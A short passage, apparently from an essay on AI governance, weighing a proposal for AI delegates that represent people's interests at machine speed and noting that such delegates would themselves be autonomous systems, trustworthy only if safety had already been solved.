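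They also propose AI delegates that could represent people's interests as fast as other machines act. A delegate would remove the delay, but it would have to act without asking its owner about every decision, which would make it an autonomous AI itself. Its owner could trust it only if its developers had already learned how to make such systems safe.
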